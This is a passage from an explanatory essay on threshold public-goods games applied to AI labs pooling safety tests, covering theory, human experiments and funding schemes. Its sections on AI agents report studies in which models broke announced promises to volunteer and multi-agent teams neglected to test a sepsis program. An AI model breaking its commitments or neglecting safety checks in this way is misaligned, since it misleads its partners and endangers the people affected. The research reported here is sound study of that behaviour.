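Returning to the old cost would save the pool only if it happened early enough. If the cost goes back to 0.25 while the rate is still 0.3, the rate climbs back to 0.58 because it is above the tipping point of 0.24. If the rate has already fallen to 0.2, the pool continues to collapse, even though it used to be stable at that cost. To reverse the decline from there, the cost would have to drop below 0.20. From a rate of 0.1, it would have to drop below 0.07, and from a rate of zero, the pool cannot recover as long as contributing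 costs anything.

This dependence on history is called hysteresis. *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (2012) describes simulations of a related game in which the researchers slowly raised the return on contributions, then lowered it. The level of cooperation depended partly on the direction of the change, even when players could not punish one another. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports experiments in 134 Honduran villages showing that real groups can also settle into lasting high or low levels of giving.

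A pool of three named labs can unravel faster. Suppose that Labs A, B and C each contribute at a cost of 0.4, and that C's cost then jumps above 1. C leaves, and the pool will fail unless another lab takes its place. If A and B expect no replacement, both should leave at once to avoid their own costs of 0.4. But each of the three outside labs would gain 0.6 by replacing C, provided that A and B stay, so the outside labs face a volunteer's dilemma of their own. Diekmann's formula gives about a 75% chance that at least one of them will step in if they cannot consult one another. A pool would be safer if its members agreed in advance on who replaces a lab that leaves.

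### Larger groups

Nöldeke and Peña studied how the best symmetric equilibrium, which is the stable contribution rate where one exists, changes when a group grows but the threshold stays the same. Each member contributes less often, the pool is less likely to succeed, and each member's expected payoff falls. With a threshold of one, by contrast, the expected payoff is the same for any group size.

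The table applies their equations to a pool that needs three programmes. If the cost of contributing is above the figure in the second column, labs that choose independently contribute nothing.

| Number of labs | Critical cost | Stable rate at *c* = 0.25 | Success at *c* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 94% |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 79% |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 71% |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 63% |
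| Extremely many | 0.27 | close to 0 | 49% |

At a cost of 0.4, a pool of four labs would have a stable contribution rate of 0.78 and succeed 79% of the time, while a pool of five or more would collapse. Nöldeke and Peña call the size of the largest workable group the critical group size. In their example, with a threshold of six and a cost of 0.2, this size is 22.

If the cost is low enough, there is no critical size. As the group grows, the expected number of contributors levels off above zero, even though each member's probability of contributing shrinks towards zero. Palfrey and Rosenthal's remark that mixed equilibria "disappear" in large groups fits the individual probabilities but not the expected number. At a cost of 0.25 and a threshold of three, the expected number settles at about 2.6, and the pool still succeeds nearly half the time.

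These results depend on all members having the same known cost. Nöldeke and Peña note that private costs can change the effect of group size, as they do in the volunteer's dilemma.

A larger group may also need more contributors. If twelve labs had twice as many models to test and needed six programmes, the critical cost would fall to 0.24. A cost of 0.25, which a group of six labs could manage, would then be too high, even though half the labs must still contribute.

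Peña and colleagues consider tasks that fail if more than a fixed number of members hold back. Their examples include a company whose computer security depends on nearly all its employees following instructions. A testing pool would be like this if, for instance, its results were useful only when no more than three labs stayed out. In a group of six, that means three must contribute, but in a group of twelve, nine must. At a cost of 0.25, going from six labs to twelve raises the stable rate from 0.58 to 0.77 but lowers the chance of success from 79% to 70%. It also raises the tipping point from 0.24 to 0.69. Peña and colleagues prove that as such groups grow, the stable rate approaches one while the range of starting points that lead to it shrinks to nothing. Nearly everyone in a large group like this would contribute, but a small drop in the contribution rate could make cooperation collapse.

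### Not knowing the threshold

The labs may not know how many test programmes are enough. McBride shows that this uncertainty can increase or reduce contributions, depending on how the cost compares with the benefit. In his model, everyone knows the probability of each possible threshold. A lab that would be the fourth contributor, for example, is pivotal only if the threshold is four.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be two, three or four, and the labs can agree on who contributes. A fourth contributor then has a one-in-three chance of being pivotal. If contributing costs 0.25, that chance is high enough to justify it, so four labs contribute instead of three and the pool is certain to succeed. If contributing costs 0.4, the chance is too low for the fourth lab or any other, so no lab contributes, even though three would have done so under a known threshold of three.

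Labs that choose independently are more sensitive to the same uncertainty, which lowers their critical cost from 0.35 to 0.28. At a cost of 0.10, the uncertainty raises the stable rate from 0.74 to 0.78, because a contribution beyond the third is less likely to be redundant. At a cost of 0.25, it lowers the rate from 0.58 to 0.53.

Uncertainty about the threshold also creates a gap between what is good for one lab and what is good for the group. Suppose that three programmes will be enough with a probability of 80%, and that otherwise the pool needs four. A fourth lab would pay 0.25 for a 20% chance of securing a benefit of 1, so it stays out and the pool fails one time in five. For the group, that fourth programme is worth 1.2, almost five times what it costs. When the threshold is known, a group that agrees on its contributors doesn't have this problem, because it can stop at exactly the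 right number. Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, found a similar result when the total cost of the good is uncertain. In many cases, every equilibrium provides too little.

McBride adds that people who dislike risk will worry less about making an unneeded contribution, since they still get the benefit, and more about contributing when too few others do. Cautious labs might therefore contribute less to an uncertain pool than these figures imply. Caution had the opposite effect in the volunteer's dilemma, because volunteering was the safe choice. McBride's experiment gave only moderate support to his predictions about uncertainty.

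### When failure may do no harm

In the games so far, the labs always lose the benefit if the pool fails. But labs might skip a set of safety tests without anything bad happening. Collective-risk games represent this by giving each player something to lose. If too few players contribute, everyone loses it with probability *r*, and otherwise everyone keeps it.

A pivotal contributor then removes a risk instead of securing a certain benefit, so the condition for contributing has *rb* in place of *b*. For six labs and a threshold of three, it becomes

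10*p*²(1 − *p*)³ × *rb* = *c*.

A stable rate of contribution exists only if the probability of disaster is above about 72% when the cost of contributing is 0.25, or above 29% when the cost is 0.10. A lab that thinks disaster is unlikely therefore has little reason to contribute, however large the loss would be for the other labs.

*Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulates groups of six that need at least three contributors, each contributing at a cost of 0.10. The risk in each game is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Some players always contribute, some never do, and a third type pays a fee to learn the risk before deciding and contributes only if it exceeds a personal limit. When that limit was 0.2, so that informed players acted even on fairly small risks, they raised both the level of cooperation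 and the share of groups that reached the threshold. When the limit was 0.6 or 0.8, groups did worse than they would have with only the first two types.

The risk and the cost may depend on how many contribute. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) models a group in which cooperation gradually reduces both, while a high risk raises the cost of cooperating. AI labs might see something similar if shared tools made each new test programme cheaper. In this model, the worst outcome, in which nobody contributes and both the risk and the cost are at their highest, is always stable. Under some conditions one or two better outcomes are also stable, and the starting levels of cooperation, risk and cost determine which outcome the group reaches.

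Wang and colleagues also varied the threshold in groups of eight. A higher threshold led to more cooperation and slightly more success in the stable state, but groups reached that state from fewer starting points. The six-lab pool behaves the same way. With a cost of 0.25, raising the threshold from three programmes to four raises the stable rate from 0.58 to 0.76 and success from 79% to 85%, but it also raises the tipping point from 0.24 to 0.42. A pool that needs more programmes may therefore do better once it is running, but be harder to start.

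Because the starting point matters, Wang and colleagues suggest that a temporary subsidy could have a permanent effect. If six labs contributed at a rate of 0.1, a subsidy that brought the cost below 0.07 would make the rate rise. The subsidy could shrink only as the rate rose, but once the rate had passed 0.24, the labs could pay the full cost of 0.25 themselves.

Making the tests more effective would not help start a pool in the same way. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a separate protective service that some members pay extra to run. The service reduces the risk for everyone, including members who contribute nothing, but only when enough people take part. Greater effectiveness can create a stable state in which providers and free riders coexist. But when almost nobody contributes,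 a lone provider cannot activate the service, so its effectiveness makes no difference to that provider.

The same is true of the six labs at a cost of 0.4. If better tests doubled the benefit to 2, the pool would gain a stable contribution rate of 0.63 and a tipping point of about 0.20. Labs already contributing at a rate of 0.3 would move up to the stable rate. Labs that had stopped contributing would still have no reason to start, because the first programme would be wasted unless two others followed.

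## What people and AI agents do in threshold games

In theory, players who choose independently stop contributing once the cost passes a certain share of the benefit, while players who settle on who contributes can succeed at any cost below the benefit. Experiments show how closely real groups follow either pattern when they play for money and cannot talk.

### Ten people who need five contributors

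In *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, Cadsby and Maynes (1999) ran 45 sessions with economics and business students at two Canadian universities. Each session had ten participants and usually lasted 25 rounds. Participants each received 10 tokens per round and decided privately how many to give to the group. If the total reached a threshold, all ten received the same reward, including anyone who had given nothing.

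Nine of the sessions closely resemble the testing pool. People had to give all 10 of their tokens or none, the threshold was 50 tokens, and contributors got no refund if the group fell short. The group therefore needed five of its ten members to contribute, each giving 10 tokens for a benefit equal to the reward. Another 12 sessions had the same threshold and no refund, but people could give any part of their tokens.

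| Reward to each member | Step return | Share who gave (all or nothing) | Success (all or nothing) | Success (any amount) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 1.5 | not tested | not tested | 0 of 50 rounds |
| 11 | 2.2 | 14% | 1 of 50 rounds | 9 of 75 rounds |
| 20 | 4 | 22% | 5 of 39 rounds | 13 of 64 rounds |
| 30 | 6 | 18% | 3 of 50 rounds | 12 of 50 rounds |
| 40 | 8 | 36% | 16 of 50 rounds | 24 of 50 rounds |
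| 85 | 17 | 61% | 23 of 25 rounds | not tested |

Palfrey and Rosenthal's condition fits the all-or-nothing results fairly well. For ten identical players and a threshold of five, the critical cost is 0.26 of the benefit, so contributing 10 tokens makes sense only if the reward is above about 38. Below that level, people still contributed now and then, but rarely five in the same round. At a reward of 85, the theory predicts that 65% of people contribute and that groups succeed 91% of the time, which is very close to what happened. At 40, just above the limit, it predicts 49% and 60%, but the groups did much worse. The close match at 85 may be partly luck, because there was only one session at that reward and two at each of the others.

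An understanding about which five people should give would have worked at every reward in the all-or-nothing game, because the benefit was always larger than the cost. But groups could not talk, and they seldom reached such an understanding. This is discouraging for the six labs. At a cost of 0.25, their pool has the same proportions as the game with a reward of 40, since half the group must contribute and the benefit is four times the cost. At a cost of 0.4, the pool falls between the games with rewards of 20 and 30, where groups succeeded in about one round in eleven.

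### Total gain and individual gain

Researchers measure how attractive a threshold good is by its step return (total benefit over total cost) and its net reward, also called the net return, which is what each member would gain if everyone split the total cost equally. For the six-lab pool, raising the cost from 0.25 to 1.5 lowers the step return from 8 to 1.33 and the net reward from 0.875 to 0.25.

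The two measures can give different results. In three of Cadsby and Maynes's settings without refunds, each member stood to gain 15 tokens from an equal split, but the step return fell from 7 to 4 to 3 as the threshold rose from 25 to 50 to 75 tokens. People had to risk more for the same gain at the higher thresholds. When they could give any amount, groups succeeded in 16 of 25 rounds at the 25-token threshold, 13 of 64 at 50, and none of 25 at 75.

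Cadsby, Croson and colleagues (2008), in *Step return versus net reward*, brought together researchers from the two sides in what they called an adversarial collaboration. Alberti and Cartwright (2010), in *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?*, summarise the results of this and earlier work. Groups succeed more often when the step return is higher. A higher net reward seems to make groups do worse in the first few rounds but better once they have experience. A project that offers each member a large gain may therefore do badly at first.

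Groups typically succeed about 40 to 60% of the time, according to a meta-analysis by Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks that Alberti and Cartwright cite. The all-or-nothing groups in the table succeeded less often than this at every reward except 85.

How well groups do also depends on how much money their members have. Alberti and Cartwright put 120 students at the University of Kent in fixed groups of five for 25 rounds and varied how much money each person had. They kept the step return constant and refunded contributions if a group fell short. Groups did relatively well when members had either little money or plenty, and worst in between. When members had little, nearly everyone had to give, so nobody could free ride. When they had plenty, a few people could pay for the good themselves. In between, the group needed substantial contributions from many people but could manage without any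 one of them. A pool that needs three of six labs is in this middle range.

### Splitting the cost

At every reward where Cadsby and Maynes tested both rules, groups succeeded more often when people could give some of their tokens than when they had to give all or none. Partial giving lets the group split the total equally, which gives everyone an obvious amount to contribute, whereas under the all-or-nothing rule the group has to settle which members will provide the whole amount. Among groups that ended up near the threshold, 45% of people gave exactly the equal share in the first round. By the last five rounds 24% did, though many others gave similar amounts.

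If a programme costs 1.5, an equal split among all six labs would also bring each lab's cost below its benefit, since each would pay 0.75 of the 4.5 bill for a benefit of 1. Cadsby and Maynes tested the same proportions in one session, with a threshold of 75 tokens and a reward of 10, so an equal share was 7.5. The group reached the threshold in 2 of 25 rounds. Average contributions fell from 36 tokens in the first five rounds to 2 in the last five. A cost-sharing rule that makes the pool worthwhile for every lab may therefore fail if each lab can still choose whether to pay.

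### Contributions over 25 rounds

In many public-goods experiments, contributions decline as the game goes on. In threshold games, groups more often drift towards either contributing almost nothing or sustaining their contributions. In one session with a reward of 7.5, contributions fell from an average of 39 tokens in the first five rounds to 11 in the next five, and almost to zero by the end. In a session with a reward of 30, they dipped from 53 to 43, then recovered to 51.

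Another group with the same rules and a reward of 30 reached the threshold only once, compared with 11 times for the group that recovered. One of its ten members never gave anything, and another gave an average of 0.36 tokens per round. The other eight could still have reached the threshold by giving 6.25 tokens each instead of 5, but they gave up. A pool of AI labs could face the same problem if one or two large companies stayed out.

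Groups often succeeded in reaching an equilibrium but then left it, especially when some members were paying more than others. Cadsby and Maynes suggest that people who cut their contributions were trying to make others pay more. Feige (2016), in *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*, compares dividing the cost to bargaining over a pie, since members still have to agree on who pays what even when they all think the project is worthwhile.

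*Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2010) found that coordination often failed in a one-shot experiment, where groups had no chance to adjust. Imposing a minimum project size at best did not help and often made matters worse. If labs renewed their pool every year, 25 rounds would take 25 years, so the early rounds of repeated experiments may be the most relevant.

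Labs also differ from these groups in other ways. A session took about an hour and a half, and Cadsby and Maynes set the stakes at around 28 Canadian dollars per person. A lab's decision would involve far more money and need approval from its board and lawyers. Labs can negotiate, which should help them agree on who contributes. But they are also rivals, and one may dislike paying for something that helps another, whereas the students' earnings didn't depend on how well the others did.

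### AI agents and a single volunteer

Researchers have also had language models play these games. The agents are copies of a model that read the rules in a prompt and reply with a choice.

In *Coopshift*, three copies of the same model played 200 rounds of the volunteer's dilemma at four ratios of cost to benefit. The paper tested seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of training: after learning to predict text (the base model), after training on demonstrations of good answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. The table shows how often models volunteered when they could see up to 40 past rounds, next to the rate in Diekmann's symmetric equilibrium for three players.

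| Cost as a share of the benefit | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric equilibrium | 65% | 39% | 21% | 6% |
| Base models | 81% | 77% | 75% | 70% |
| After training on demonstrations | 52% | 49% | 44% | 42% |
| After training on preferences or rewards | 46% | 43% | 37% | 34% |

The models responded only weakly to the cost of volunteering. Between the lowest and highest ratios, the equilibrium volunteering rate falls by 58 percentage points, while the rate for fully trained models fell by 12. They volunteered less often than the theory predicts when the cost was low and far more often when it was high.

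Seeing more past rounds also made trained models less cooperative. When the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 40, cooperation across six games fell by an average of 11 points for fully trained models and 1 point for base models. One possible reason is that once one player stops cooperating, the other does too, and neither starts again.

The same models were much more willing to join a project that benefited only its contributors. In this game, two or three of the three players had to join, and anyone who stayed out received a safe payment. Fully trained models joined 70% to 85% of the time, even though joining could leave them with nothing. They seem to have been more willing to risk a failed project than to do a job that another player might do for them.

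### Promises between AI agents

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick. Five agents played ten rounds of each game, with 20 repetitions. In every round, each agent made a private plan, announced in turn what it would do, and then chose freely.

In the volunteer's dilemma, if at least one agent volunteered, each volunteer received 0 and the others received 1. If nobody did, everyone lost 5. A volunteer therefore gave up 1 to avoid a possible drop of 6, from 1 to −5. The table shows average payoffs in this game and three others from the experiment when all five agents used the same model.

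| Game | Best possible average | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | 0.80 | −0.73 | −1.39 | −0.38 |
| Shared lake, which collapses if the agents catch too many fish | 3.00 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 2.05 |
| Joint project, where the lowest effort sets the reward | 5.00 | 0.62 | 5.00 | 2.44 |
| Public good with no threshold | 7.50 | 5.15 | 5.59 | 5.38 |

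All three models earned less in the volunteer's dilemma than the 0 they would have earned by always volunteering. The Claude groups' payoffs were so low that at least 28% of their rounds must have had no volunteer, compared with 11% in the symmetric equilibrium.

Promises may have discouraged volunteering, because an agent that believes another's promise has no reason to volunteer itself. In the first round, no Claude or Llama agent volunteered in any of the 20 groups, although 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents had said they would. From the second round on, the Llama groups averaged slightly above zero, but the Claude groups stayed well below zero.

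The result for Claude was the opposite in the joint project, where every agent's effort mattered and none could rely on the rest. The Claude agents kept all their promises and gave full effort every time. This agrees with the theory that a group has no free riders when it needs every member, but the other two models did much worse.

In groups that mixed models, some models volunteered more often than others. Members of the same group earn different amounts in this game only when they volunteer at different rates, so the gap in volunteering can be calculated from the gap in payoffs. When a single Llama agent announced first in a group with four GPT agents, it volunteered about 53 percentage points more often than they did. With four Claude agents instead, the difference was 62 points. But when two Llama agents played with three agents of either other model, they volunteered less often than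 their partners, so a model's behaviour with one set of partners doesn't reliably predict its behaviour with another.

### When AI agents need each other

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared games in which one player's restraint may be enough with games that need restraint from both. They wrote 1,535 two-player scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks and gave them to 15 models. In Chicken, disaster follows only if neither player gives way, much as in a two-player volunteer's dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone does worst, as in a threshold game that needs everyone to contribute.

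On average, the models made the choice that was best for the pair in 77% of the Chicken scenarios and 57% of the Stag Hunts. Thirteen of the 15 models did better at Chicken. The gap was especially wide for GPT-5.2, which scored 91% at Chicken and 31% at Stag Hunt. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because in many Chicken scenarios one player giving way scores as well as both giving way. Still, a player in a Stag Hunt has no reason to free ride, so the failures there suggest that the models were avoiding the risk of cooperating alone.

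### When the cost is higher than the benefit

The pool with a cost of 1.5 is an all-or-nothing game in which a full contribution costs more than its benefit, and none of these threshold experiments tested such a game. In Cadsby and Maynes's all-or-nothing version, the lowest reward was 11 tokens for a cost of 10, and groups succeeded once in 50 rounds. In *Coopshift*'s volunteer's dilemma, the cost was at most 0.875 of the benefit.

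The closest evidence comes from public-goods games without a threshold. In these games, each unit a player gives returns less than one unit to that player but more than one to the group, so giving always loses the player money. In the pool with a cost of 1.5, a pivotal lab gets back 0.67 for every unit it spends.

In *Coopshift*'s game, each unit given returned 0.4 to 0.8 units to the giver, and fully trained models gave 31% to 42% of the time. In Shi and colleagues' game, the return was 0.3. The average payoffs imply that GPT agents gave 6% of their tokens, Llama agents 15% and Claude agents 24%. Giving in the Claude groups rose from 0% in the first round to 43% in the last, while in the Llama groups it fell from 40% to 8%.

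*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Seven agents received 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds. When all seven were in the same group, an agent got back only about 0.23 of each token it contributed. Agents could join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another.

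| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share giving 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the earlier experiment on which this one was based gave an average of 18.3 tokens. The reasoning models gave less than the ordinary ones, although o3-mini gave more at its higher reasoning setting. Even so, its groups earned only 37 tokens per round at that setting, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had given anything. Punishment is a likely cause, because it took one token from the punisher and three from the target.

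These games probably make a pool with a cost of 1.5 look more promising than it is, because they have no threshold. Every token in them does some good, whereas a lab that funds one programme out of three may achieve nothing. The agents also differ from labs, whose investors, lawyers and safety staff may want different things. Shi and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own payout, so the results partly measure how models follow that instruction. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies.

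### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

A team can neglect a shared task even when its members have nothing to gain by leaving it to others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single Claude agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost limit that made that goal impossible to meet, so the agents had to choose how much weight to give each.

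Programs built by teams caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents who would act on a problem when alone leave it to others when in a group. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. In a statistical analysis of all five models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained the gap in the news task less clearly.

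Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did group chats or having agents review one another's work. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped more. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. A written statement of the safety requirements added 15 points on its own, and using both added 32.

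The study covered only Claude models, and it was not strictly a volunteer's dilemma because the agents shared a goal and gave up nothing by checking the program. Even so, naming a lead solves the same problem as agreeing on a volunteer, because the lead can't expect anyone else to do the job. The project manager could appoint a lead in these teams, but competing labs have no manager above them to do so.

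## Sharing the cost, refunding it and taking turns

Competing labs can still change how much each pays, and when. This matters most when a test programme costs a contributor 1.5 but brings it a benefit of only 1. The pool is still worth 6 to the six labs together and costs 4.5, so they gain 1.5 overall if they can find an arrangement that every lab is willing to join.

### Splitting the bill

If all six labs pay 0.75, each gains 0.25. But a lab that pays first may lose its money if the others don't follow. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, study refunds as a safeguard, with a streetlight as the example. Residents each offer any amount they like. If the offers cover the cost, a collector buys the light. Otherwise, everyone gets a refund.

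For the six labs, any set of offers that adds up to exactly 4.5 is an equilibrium, as long as no lab offers more than its benefit of 1. A lab that offered less would make the pool fail, and one that offered more would get nothing extra. But failure can be an equilibrium too. If every lab offers 0.6, the total is only 3.6, and a lab that wanted to close the gap alone would have to raise its offer to 1.5, which is more than its benefit.

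Bagnoli and Lipman argue that sensible players would avoid such failures. Suppose two residents each value a light at 0.6, and it costs 1. Neither should offer more than 0.6, so an offer below 0.4 can never buy the light, while a larger offer is refunded if the light isn't built. Once one resident offers at least 0.4, the other can complete the purchase for 0.6 or less. They prove more generally that every equilibrium that survives their tests of sensible play provides the good whenever it is worth more than it costs. The proof assumes that everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else. Labs that kept their benefits secret might offer too little, each hoping that the others would make up the difference.

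A refund also helps when each contributor has to pay for a whole programme, provided that the programme costs less than the benefit. A lab then pays only if at least two others contribute, so contributing is worthwhile when

*b* × (chance that exactly two others contribute) ≥ *c* × (chance that at least two others contribute).

When contributors are rare, the two chances are almost equal, because a third or fourth contributor is very unlikely. Contributing then makes sense at any cost below *b*, and the tipping point disappears. At a cost of 0.4, six labs that choose independently contribute nothing without a refund, but with a refund they have a stable contribution rate of 0.49 and the pool succeeds 63% of the time.

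At a cost of 1.5, a refund alone does not help. A lab that pledges 1.5 gets its money back if the pool fails and loses 0.5 if it succeeds, so it is better off if the pool fails. Refunds also work only for things an organiser can give back, such as pledged money, and not for the months a lab's staff have already spent on testing.

### When volunteers share the cost

In the volunteer's dilemma, where one programme is enough, all the labs that volunteer could divide its cost. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, analyse this version. A lab is indifferent between volunteering and holding back when

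*b*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = *c* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*] / (*np*).

The left-hand side is the same as in Diekmann's game, and the right-hand side is a volunteer's expected share of the cost. With six labs and a cost of 0.25, sharing the cost raises the equilibrium rate of volunteering from 24% to 36% and the chance of success from 81% to 93%. At a cost of 0.4, the chance of success rises from 67% to 85%. Larger groups are still less likely to succeed, even though each volunteer's share may be very small.

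Sharing a cost of 1.5 doesn't help, because a volunteer changes the outcome only when nobody else volunteers, and it then bears the whole cost for a benefit of 1.

Weesie and Franzen tested their predictions by mailing questionnaires to students at the University of Berne, 465 of whom answered all the control questions correctly. The benefit was 100 points, worth 10 Swiss francs, and volunteering cost 40 or 80 points. The table shows how many people volunteered and, in brackets, how often a group would succeed at that rate.

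| Group size | Cost 40, not shared | Cost 40, shared | Cost 80, not shared | Cost 80, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% (71%) | 66% (88%) | 21% (38%) | 53% (78%) |
| 4 | 24% (67%) | 41% (88%) | 18% (55%) | 25% (68%) |
| 8 | 24% (89%) | 22% (86%) | 15% (73%) | 29% (94%) |

Sharing the cost roughly doubled the odds that a person volunteered. The exact predictions fitted poorly, mainly because people in groups of eight volunteered more than predicted. As in other experiments on the volunteer's dilemma, the larger groups did not fail more often.

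The volunteers could instead draw lots to decide which of them pays the full cost. The expected cost is the same, but Weesie and Franzen show that people who dislike risk should volunteer more often when the cost is divided.

Working together may also lower the total cost. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, Amir, Machowska and Tian set the benefit at 1 and assume that if *m* players volunteer, each bears a cost of *c* raised to the power *m*. If *c* is 0.25, a lone volunteer bears a cost of 0.25, while two bear 0.0625 each, or half as much in total. Their examples include navies that fight piracy, since each navy can patrol the waters closest to it.

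In this model, larger groups can be more likely to succeed even though each member volunteers less often, but only at low costs, where the pool is very likely to succeed anyway. At a cost of 0.25, the chance of success is above 99% for groups of any size. At 0.4, it falls from 96% with two labs to 91% with six. The formula doesn't apply to a cost of 1.5, because it implies that a second volunteer would raise each one's cost to 2.25. Shared tools could still make the three-programme pool viable if they brought the cost of a programme below 1.

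### Paying the contributors

If three named labs do the testing at a cost of 1.5 each, each of them needs a payment of at least 0.5 to break even. The other three labs gain 1 each from a successful pool, so they could pay 0.5 each and still be better off by 0.5. If they paid 0.75 each, all six labs would end up with 0.25, the same as if they had split the cost equally.

It is important to name the three labs first, because the pool would not be worth having if the labs chose independently. A programme costs 1.5, and a payment would have to bring the net cost below about 0.35, so each contributor would need at least 1.15. Even then, some rounds would produce too few programmes and others too many, and the labs would spend more on testing than they gained from it, however often they contributed. At a contribution rate of 0.58, for example, the six labs would gain about 4.75 on average and spend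 5.22. Payments between labs can't change that combined loss.

Chen and colleagues studied a shared reward, a fixed sum that all contributors divide. It suits cheaper programmes, because their model assumes that a player loses more from failure than from contributing, which rules out a cost of 1.5 when the benefit is 1. Once the reward exceeds one contributor's cost, some players start to contribute, and the contribution rate may settle at a low or high level depending on where it started. Above a second critical reward level, only one rate is stable.

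At a cost of 0.4, the two levels are close together. If six labs start from zero, a reward of 0.41 leaves them contributing only about 1% of the time. At a reward of about 0.43, the low rate disappears and they climb to contributing 55% of the time, at which point the pool succeeds 75% of the time. A fee of about 0.07 per lab would fund the reward. Chen and colleagues found that shared rewards were most effective for their size when contributing cost less than about 40% of the loss from failure, and when the task needed no more than about half the group.

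In this model, contributors receive the reward even if the pool fails, so a sponsor would sometimes pay and get no usable results. Chen and colleagues assume the money comes either from outside or from a compulsory fee. A voluntary reward fund would have a free-rider problem of its own, because a lab that helped with testing but paid nothing into the fund would do better than one that did both.

In the pool with a cost of 1.5, each of the three labs that do no testing would like the other two to pay the whole 1.5. But this problem is easier than the original one, because a lab can pay its share of 0.5 and still gain. The refund mechanism that failed for a contribution of 1.5 could therefore work here.

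### Paying a bonus if the pool fails

An assurance contract binds the people who sign it only if enough others sign too. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, points out that if signing takes any effort, a person who expects the others to refuse will refuse as well. Tabarrok therefore adds a bonus, which the organiser pays to everyone who signed if too few people sign.

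Suppose an organiser offers to run all three programmes if all six labs sign and pay 0.75 each. The table shows one lab's payoff with no bonus and with a bonus of 0.05.

| | All five other labs sign | At least one other lab refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, no bonus | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sign, bonus of 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, signing is each lab's best choice whatever the others do. All six therefore sign, and the organiser never has to pay the bonus. The labs must still believe that it would pay, so it needs up to 0.25 in reserve in case five labs sign and one refuses.

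A bonus cannot make up for a price above the benefit. If the contract needed only three signatures but charged each signer 1.5, two labs would sign to collect the bonus. No third lab would join them, because its signature would bring the contract into force and leave it 0.5 worse off, so the organiser would pay two bonuses and have no pool.

Tabarrok's result is weaker when people know only their own benefits. If each person's benefit is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, the organiser's most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time in large groups.

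The bonus can also be a percentage of what each person pledges. According to *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017), the group always provides the good in equilibrium as long as the bonuses total no more than the good's net value. For the six labs, that value is 1.5, a third of the 4.5 they need to raise. With a larger bonus, the labs could profit more by falling just short of the target than by reaching it.

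In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested a 20% bonus with students in groups of ten. A project was worth between 20 and 100 to each member, and the group had two minutes to pledge a total of 300. Members could see pledges as they came in, and everyone got a refund if the group missed the target.

| Bonus if the campaign failed | Campaigns that succeeded | Average shortfall in failed campaigns |
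|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

Both kinds of bonus raised the success rate significantly, but the difference between them was too small to be conclusive. The early bonus also brought in pledges sooner, with the average campaign raising 234 by halfway, compared with about 165 in the other two conditions. Pledges kept coming after the early bonus expired, apparently because people were more willing to give once they had seen others do so. When people could earn a bonus at any time, many held back until the last few seconds, and some groups then narrowly missed the target.

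These projects were worth about twice their cost, whereas the six-lab pool is worth only a third more than its cost. Even with a bonus, about a third of the campaigns failed, so an organiser should expect to pay the bonus sometimes. The organiser may still want to offer a bonus if labs doubt it can deliver useful tests. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025) shows that organisers with strong projects are more willing to promise a bonus because they are less likely to have to pay it, so the promise can reassure investors.

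### Seed money

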